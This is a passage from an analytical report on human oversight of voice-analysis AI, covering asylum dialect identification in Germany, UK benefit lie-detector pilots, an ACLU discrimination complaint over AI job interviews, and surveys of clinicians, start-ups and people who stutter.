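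Independent evidence of accuracy has been slow to appear. In a 2022 freedom-of-information request, *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, Ozkul noted that BAMF had expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018, and asked to see them. A technical university in Nuremberg carried out an external evaluation in 2024, but as of June 2026 the results were unpublished and had no publication date.

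There is little public evidence about individual applicants. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some people's cases, but gives no details. Interviewed in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025), Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who came to Germany in 2019, remembered officials leading him into a room full of screens. That memory doesn't establish whether DIAS analysed his voice or affected his case. To trace the software's influence, an outsider would need the dialect report, hearing record and written decision for the same person.

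An applicant can dispute the report at the hearing and offer other evidence. He might explain that he spent six years in Egypt, or produce a school certificate. But he receives little information about the procedure, and cannot find out how the software classified his speech or how much the result influenced the decision. Verfassungsblog found no pending court cases about DIAS.

AlgorithmWatch lists Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania as participants in a pilot project, and the EU's asylum agency plans a common language-detection tool as part of a ten-year programme. Manzotti expects border officials to use it during the EU's new pre-entry screening, although the screening rules don't mention language analysis. Officials must finish the screening within seven days. An applicant could have his disagreement recorded on the screening form, but that would not change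 the outcome. Officials could then send him into a border procedure with fewer safeguards before anyone had heard his full story.

### British benefit offices and voice risk analysis

From 2007, British councils tested software that was supposed to detect lies in telephone calls about housing benefit and council tax benefit. Jobcentres, the government's employment offices, tried it too. The Israeli company Nemesysco made the software, and the contractor Capita supplied it.

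The software measured changes in the voice as signs of stress, then treated stress as a sign that a statement might be untrue. The second step is especially weak because, as The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* explains, honest people may be stressed by the fear that nobody will believe them. A claimant who could lose her rent money has good reason to fear this.

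In *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010) studied four of the areas for the government. Claimants first filled in the usual paper form. A council or Capita employee then rang those with suitable claims and asked simple questions, such as their name and address, to establish how each person normally sounded. The employee then read out scripted questions about income, savings and other circumstances. If the software registered a risk, the employee saw a message flash on the screen and heard a beep, but could not challenge the answer under the script.

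At the end of the call, she put the claimant on hold and decided what to do. She considered the alerts, any "behaviours" such as nervous laughter or stalling, and her own experience of benefit claims. The council fast-tracked low-risk claims and made further checks on high-risk ones, which varied by area.

| Area | Who made the calls | What followed a high-risk result |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | Council staff | A second call, or a request for documents |
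| Barking and Dagenham | Capita | The claimant had 24 hours to ring back for a second call, then received a letter with one more chance before cancellation |
| Coventry | Council staff | The claimant had five days to ring back and arrange a second call |
| Doncaster | Council staff | A second call at first, replaced after three months by a home visit |

Staff liked the new telephone process but not the lie detector's beeps. In Aberdeen, the fastest claim took 23 minutes from the call to completion, while the old process could take six to eight weeks. Staff also described claimants admitting to extra savings near the end of a call. They gave most of the credit to the telephone conversation and the script, and ranked the beeps last. "It'll beep against the wind if they're outside," one Coventry employee said, and others had similar trouble with background noise. A council that looked only at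 faster claims and extra admissions could easily have credited the lie detector with benefits that came from phoning claimants. Switching off the beeps for a random half of calls would have separated their effect from that of the call itself, as suppressing alerts did in the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial.

Harrow, the first council to test the system, saved an estimated £420,000, and ministers believed wider use could save £30 million a year, according to The Independent's *'Lie detectors' will help catch benefit fraudsters*. Later results were much less encouraging. Personnel Today's *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* reports that only 37% of the people initially identified as lying in a Nottingham jobcentre had actually lied. Only five of the 23 pilots with results showed any success, according to Benefits and Work's *DWP ditches lie detector plans*.

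The 37% figure means that the checks fell mostly on honest people, but judging how well the software worked also requires knowing what share of all callers lied. If that share was 10%, a group in which 37% had lied would be a useful shortlist, but if it was 37%, the flags were no better than random selection. Where staff combined the flags with their own judgement, as in the council pilots, even a useful shortlist would not show that the software had helped.

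Two of the councils, Coventry and Doncaster, took part in a better test, designed to check whether call handlers found problems because they expected to. When a claim went to a second call, an officer who knew nothing about the first call also visited the claimant at home, to see whether the visit led to the same result. Officers also visited 5% of the fast-tracked claimants, which could reveal cases the process had missed.

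The government abandoned the technology in 2010, after trials that had cost £2.16 million, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) explains that the department could not conclude that the system worked effectively and consistently for benefit claims. The department therefore treated a lack of good evidence as a reason to stop, even though staff reviewed every alert. Some councils remained interested. Bloodworth reports in *Three things you should know about benefit fraud 'lie detector' tests* that of 200 councils that later answered a campaign group's questions, 24 had used the software or were considering it.

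Claimants could refuse the call and apply by post or in person, but few had reason to, because the opening message mentioned only "techniques and technology" for preventing fraud. Adams and colleagues interviewed 43 claimants, most of whom had not realised that software was analysing their voices. Several thought they would have been anxious if they had known, and some feared this would have made them look dishonest. Adams and colleagues remark that this could be an argument against explaining the process fully, but it is a better argument against the tool, since people cannot object to an analysis they don't know about.

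All 43 had received low-risk results. Adams and colleagues did not include the views of people whom the system had wrongly flagged or people who had given up their claims, because they could not find enough of them. The people who gave up are the more important omission. One Coventry employee regarded claimants who never rang back as suspicious people kept out of the system, but an honest person who was frightened or had no phone credit would have looked the same in the records.

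### A deaf applicant and a recorded interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed charges on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman whom the financial software company Intuit had turned down for promotion. The charges were against Intuit and HireVue, which supplies a platform for recorded job interviews. They went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. Such a charge is a request for an agency to act and does not establish that either company broke the law.

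The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes a system in which one program can transcribe an applicant's answers, another interprets the text, and a third scores the answers for job skills. The employer can then receive the scores and a report. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but it has no measurement of how accurately HireVue's software transcribed D.K.'s speech.

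D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons and had received a bonus every year. For three of those seasons she was a lead on a team of about 400 tax associates. Her manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for the next position up. She had already warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview in June 2024. She asked for a human captioner, and Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but there was no such option when she started the interview. She relied instead on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. She answered about a dozen video questions, mostly about how she would manage staff. In August she received an automated rejection, and a later email advised her to give more concise answers and practise "active listening".

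The complaint does not state what a human reviewer was meant to do, who at Intuit considered D.K.'s application, whether anyone watched the recording or how much any score counted. It also doesn't include her score or transcript. The ACLU infers that software assessed her because of how HireVue's platform works and because she received feedback that she believed the platform had generated. If Intuit did not use automatic scoring for this interview, the argument about biased scores fails, but the claim about missing captions remains.

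Intuit denies all the allegations and says it provides reasonable accommodations to every applicant, according to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. HireVue has also disputed the complaint.

The complaint also describes an earlier episode, when D.K. was answering customers' calls and Intuit used software to measure how closely she followed a script. Her score was low, and she and her manager worked out that the software was failing to recognise words she had said. According to the ACLU, her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to make the measurement more accurate. Intuit moved her from calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well. If this account is right, a person reviewed the output and found the error, but the low score stayed and D.K. lost part of her job. The manager needed the power to correct or exclude the score.

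When D.K. objected, she had the unusual advantage of knowing from her years at Intuit how to ask for adjustments. The interview invitation gave only an address for technical support. Even with that knowledge, she was afraid that asking to skip the interview might hurt her chances. She later requested her personnel file under Colorado law, and the ACLU states that Intuit had sent only minimal documents by the time of the complaint.

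If a recording and a transcript exist, one part of the dispute should be fairly easy to settle, because someone who understands D.K.'s speech could compare them and count the errors. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' invented example makes a similar check before she relies on a score.

### What a supporting role means

BAMF is right, in a narrow sense, to call DIAS an aid, because no asylum seeker automatically loses a case because of a DIAS report. It would be more useful to know how often officials would have decided differently without one.

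How much a dialect score influences an asylum decision depends on what other evidence the official has. The score would add little to a valid passport, but BAMF uses DIAS when the passport is missing or doubtful. Verfassungsblog observes that the applicant's dialect and statements are then often the only information about his origin. If the official also uses the dialect report to decide whether to believe those statements, the report affects nearly all the evidence in the file. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores suggests that a European court might give more weight to how much the official relied on the report than to its label as "supporting" evidence.

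A voice analysis report that makes an official suspicious can also lead to evidence against an honest applicant. Suppose an honest applicant has a 4% chance of getting each question about his home town wrong, through nerves, poor memory or an interpreter's mistake. With five questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 18%. If a dialect report that contradicts his account leads the official to ask 25 questions, the chance rises to about 64%. The official may then treat a wrong answer as independent confirmation of the report, even though the report prompted the extra questions.

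Manzotti objects to the order for a related reason. Staff run DIAS before the applicant has explained his situation in detail, so the result shapes the interview, and she thinks it probably prejudices the interviewer. In BAMF's defence, targeted questions let an applicant clear up a misunderstanding, which he couldn't do if an official doubted him in silence. BAMF could keep this benefit and reduce the prejudice if the interviewer recorded his own view before opening the report, as the doctor does in the depression-screening example, though some hearings would take longer.

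A British benefits claimant had a better chance of clearing herself because the council could check her income against payslips and bank statements. An officer who had seen these documents did not have to treat the software's beep as evidence. But a wrong flag still meant delay and more paperwork for someone who might be behind with the rent. The software added very little if experienced staff ignored most of the beeps, but if they followed them, it largely determined whom the council investigated.

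Intuit also had other evidence about D.K., including three seasons of results in the job below the one she applied for. If the managers read those results alongside an interview score, the score might have been only supporting evidence. It would have mattered much more if Intuit had used it to shortlist candidates before anyone looked at her record.

An organisation that describes a score as supporting evidence should therefore be able to name the evidence that would outweigh it and find files in which that happened. If BAMF's staff had accepted the applicant's account in 40 of 100 cases where a dialect report contradicted it, that would suggest they considered other evidence, but not that they believed the right 40 applicants.

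### Why these cases don't give an error rate

The ACLU believes that Intuit's interviews harm other applicants too, but it doesn't give the number of errors or the number of people assessed, and an error rate requires both. One proven case would show that a safeguard can fail, but not whether it fails for one applicant in ten or one in 100,000.

The people who complain are also unusual. D.K. had seen similar software misrecognise her speech and had lawyers willing to take her case. A deaf applicant from outside the company who received the same rejection might never suspect the software. So the absence of court cases about DIAS could mean either that it rarely does harm or that asylum seekers can't tell when it has harmed them.

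Some applicants obtain passports or birth certificates after their hearing. BAMF could use its own files to compare the origins these documents establish with the earlier dialect reports, separately for each dialect, and count how often officials had believed a wrong report. People who obtain papers may differ from those who never do, so BAMF would also need to test recordings from volunteers whose backgrounds it knows, including people from border regions and people who have lived in several countries.

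## What clinicians, patients, workers and developers say about oversight

People who file complaints about voice software are not typical, so researchers also ask clinicians, patients, developers and ordinary speakers what they want from oversight. Their answers can explain what people hope for or fear, but they are poor evidence that oversight works, because agreeing that somebody should check a score is much easier than checking it.

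### A small panel on voice AI in mental health

For her thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, Zoha Khawaja surveyed 13 people, including clinicians, ethicists and patients, over several rounds about voice AI in mental healthcare. *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI* (Stubbs, 2025) reports that 77% supported using it to improve patients' outcomes, and 92% agreed that healthcare or governmental organisations should establish governance models to oversee it.

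These percentages probably represent 10 and 12 people, so one person changing their mind would move either figure by nearly 8 points. Even if the 13 were a random sample, 77% would be consistent with support of about 46% to 95% in the wider group. But researchers usually pick members of such panels for their interest in the subject. In many multi-round surveys, participants also see the group's earlier answers and can revise their own, which helps them find common ground but can hide how much they disagreed at the start.

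Most participants (83%) agreed that healthcare practitioners should be accountable for harm that results from using voice AI tools. (This was probably 10 out of 12, with one of the 13 participants not answering, since no whole number out of 13 gives 83%.) Khawaja thinks it's unrealistic to expect overburdened clinicians to bear ultimate responsibility, and wants developers, regulators and healthcare providers to share it.

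The panel's view and Khawaja's may be compatible. A psychiatrist could be responsible for dismissing a patient's account of suicidal thoughts because the software scored the patient's voice as calm, while the developer could be responsible for a model that labelled everyone with a cold as depressed. It is unclear from the 83% figure whether the participants were thinking of responsibility as divided in this way.

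Khawaja warns that some companies offer voice tests of "mental fitness" as wellness products, which avoids the rules for medical devices, and that people who use these apps without a clinician may mistake the result for a diagnosis.

### What start-ups record about their data

For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (2026), Yuhan, Swain and colleagues approached 27 companies that develop voice biomarkers and interviewed representatives of 11 between February and May 2025. They asked how the companies recorded people, obtained consent and sought ethics review.

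The companies had no shared standard for collecting voice recordings. Interviewees described phones that compress sound differently and microphones that vary in sensitivity. They also worried about label noise, meaning errors or disagreements in the diagnoses that the software learns from. One interviewee said it "can totally destroy your algorithm" if one doctor says a patient has asthma and another says he doesn't.

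The most damaging mistake is to record patients in a clinic and healthy people at home. The software can then tell the two groups apart by the sound of the room without learning anything about the disease.

Suppose a company trained a Parkinson's detector on recordings of patients in hospitals and healthy people at home. A healthy woman records herself in a hospital waiting room, and the software flags her because of the ventilation noise. Her doctor replays the recording and hears an ordinary voice, but can't tell whether the software has picked up a tremor too slight to hear. If the supplier's documents state where each group was recorded, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the flag and can ask the woman to record herself again at home.

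A reviewer also needs to know which labels the model was trained on. If a depression model was trained on questionnaire scores, it predicts how people would answer the questionnaire. A psychiatrist who disagrees with a flag after a long interview may be disagreeing with the questionnaire rather than the model, and rechecking the model's score will not resolve that disagreement.

One company had about 50,000 research participants in India and 10,000 in four African countries, but fewer than 1,000 in Europe. Researchers know little about how language and accent affect many voice biomarkers, so a European doctor would want to see separate results for European patients before relying on that company's software.

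Yuhan and colleagues recommend three practices to start-ups:

- Record how the data came about, including the device and microphone, the sampling rate and encoding, the surroundings, the speaking task and the way someone assigned the clinical label.
- Obtain written, opt-in consent that explains in plain language that a voice can identify its owner, and let people withdraw.
- Get independent ethics review for every collection of human voice data, even at a private company with no university partner.

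At least one company in the sample already followed each practice, which is good evidence that they are commercially feasible. Only a controlled experiment could show whether the practices would help doctors catch more wrong flags.

Two of the 11 companies had sought no ethics review of their own. Another had failed to raise money and stopped operating while it still held recordings of psychiatric patients. None of the interviewees described a plan for recordings if their company closed.

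The companies provided these accounts themselves, and nobody checked them independently. Yuhan and colleagues recruited through a research consortium that promotes data standards and ethics, so the companies that replied may be more careful than the other 16. Several of the researchers belong to the same consortium, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how they interpreted the answers. For example, they are concerned about a company that wanted a shorter consent form than its data protection officer did, although patients may be more likely to read a short form.

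### Patients and employees

*Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* reports that patients saw potential in these agents but preferred to keep humans involved. One patient, a 65-year-old woman with moderate anxiety, thought an app could be "a great additional tool" because most people cannot get mental healthcare. A 23-year-old with mild anxiety also liked the idea of easier access, but worried that a single approach would not reach people stuck in a particular way of thinking.

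Those patients were considering an app that talks to them, so their preference may not apply to an ambient scribe. A patient whose doctor uses a scribe already has a human in the room, and may care more about who can hear the recording afterwards or whether the doctor will read the draft note.

Some patients mainly want the technology to arrive sooner. *Interactive Panel Summaries of the 2024 Voice AI Symposium* (Bélisle-Pipon, Anibal and colleagues, 2025) describes a talk by Breanna Leuze, who has a narrowing of the airway below her vocal cords. She had struggled to get a diagnosis and adequate monitoring, and said that remote monitoring by voice could drastically improve life for people with rare voice conditions. Requiring a specialist to review every recording before Leuze saw a result might recreate the delay she wants to avoid.

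Employees may have less choice than patients. One company in the start-up study sells voice-based mental-health screening as a mandatory part of occupational health checks. Its representative described a one-page consent form and said the company deletes people's data if they withdraw.

The company supplied this information, so it doesn't show what employees think. Some may welcome a test that could lead to treatment. To get honest answers, a researcher would need to keep participants' names from their employer, since employees who fear being flagged for depression could also be afraid to say so.

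### People who stutter and control of their recordings

For *Govern With, Not For* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues asked people who stutter how others should use and govern recordings of their speech. They interviewed eight advocates and researchers, six of whom stutter, then surveyed 83 people who stutter in China and 66 in the United States. The questions covered ethical concerns, willingness to share data and expectations about its use.

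Participants in both countries preferred uses of their speech that directly help people who stutter, such as better speech recognition, clinical support and public advocacy, over commercial or opaque uses. They did not think consent at the start was enough, and wanted strong security and regular updates on how others were using their speech.

For example, a man might donate recordings to improve dictation software, and the company might later use them to train a hiring tool that scores fluency. His original consent form would not mention this use, but telling him before the change would give him a chance to object. Telling him afterwards would be less useful, because deleting his recordings doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

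Responses from the two countries were similar even though stigma around stuttering is stronger in China. But Li and colleagues recruited through advocacy and support organisations, so they probably missed many people who hide their stutter or avoid such groups. Only 3 of the 83 Chinese respondents were aged 45 or over, compared with 17 of the 66 Americans. The researchers note that small, understaffed organisations would struggle to provide the updates participants want.

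People who want control over their speech data may still be willing to share it. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) reports that people who stutter were very willing to donate real speech, while researchers relied heavily on synthetic recordings. Speech therapists wanted diverse data with clinically meaningful labels. The label "disfluent" might be enough to train a detector, but a therapist would learn more from labels that distinguish a repeated sound from a silent block.

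### Asylum officials who used AI summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a British pilot of software that summarises asylum interviews. The software worked from written transcripts, so unlike Germany's DIAS it did not analyse anyone's voice. The pilot is still relevant because officials had to decide how far to trust an AI summary of what someone had said, much as doctors do with an AI scribe's draft.

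Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a time saving of 32%, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). These figures imply that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

Roshan Melwani, who has worked with asylum seekers at a human rights law firm, discusses the evaluation in a critical essay. He reports that 77% of the decision-makers surveyed said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but more than half suspected it did not contain enough information.

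These answers are consistent with each other, because the survey measured how useful the summaries seemed, not whether officials understood the cases correctly. For example, an applicant might describe one arrest at the start of her interview and a second, more serious one near the end. A summary that omits the second arrest makes her case quicker to understand, and an official who reads only the summary may find the case clear.

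The officials also saw better summaries than the software normally produced. According to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. Of the users of the remaining summaries, 23% were still not fully confident in the information.

If the Home Office used the software on 10,000 similar cases without that check, officials would receive about 900 defective summaries. Keeping the check would reduce the 23-minute saving by the time specialists spend on it. The reported saving apparently excludes that time, because it compares only how long the two groups of officials took.

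According to Melwani, the summaries did not refer back to the transcript. An official who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the interview for its source, which would use up some of the time the summaries saved. Links to the relevant passages would help officials check for wrong statements, but not for omissions.

The Home Office could test understanding directly by asking officials with and without summaries to list the main events in the same transcripts. Experienced caseworkers could then mark the lists without knowing which group wrote them. This would show whether the faster readers had missed anything important.

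### Where the groups want different things

Officials want to get through transcripts faster, while campaigners for applicants want a way to challenge the result. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* states that applicants are not told when officials use these tools in their cases. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation, remedies for affected applicants and a listing for the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. It also calls for full guidance for caseworkers and for consultation with civil society before any future use. An applicant who could read the summary could well notice a missing arrest, but letting her correct it would take up some of the time the officials had saved.

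Speakers and auditors can disagree about how long to keep recordings. A speaker who withdraws her consent may expect a company to delete her recordings immediately, but an auditor may need them to find out why the software failed. Companies also have reasons to restrict access. One start-up's representative worried about being partly responsible if another institution leaked shared recordings, and said that researchers fear competitors will overtake them. Yuhan and colleagues suggest arrangements that would let outsiders test a company's model without the company publishing its data. This would address the auditor's problem, but the company would still have to keep enough recordings to test, even if a speaker wanted hers deleted.

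People also disagree about how much individual consent can do. At the 2024 conference, the law professor Barbara Evans argued that consent is insufficient and that organisations should have stronger, actively enforced duties to protect people's data. Joseph Yracheta of the Native BioData Consortium described a system in which both individuals and the Cheyenne River Lakota Nation control data. Under that system, a person might want to donate her voice to a study her tribe had refused, and someone would have to decide whose choice came first.

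Speakers and clinicians may also disagree about who decides whether an output is right. For expressive communication aids, Teleki and colleagues propose that users report what they meant to convey, listeners report what they understood, and users set the criteria for success. This makes sense when the software speaks for the user. A psychiatrist screening for depression has more reason to keep the final judgement, because a seriously ill patient may insist that he is fine.
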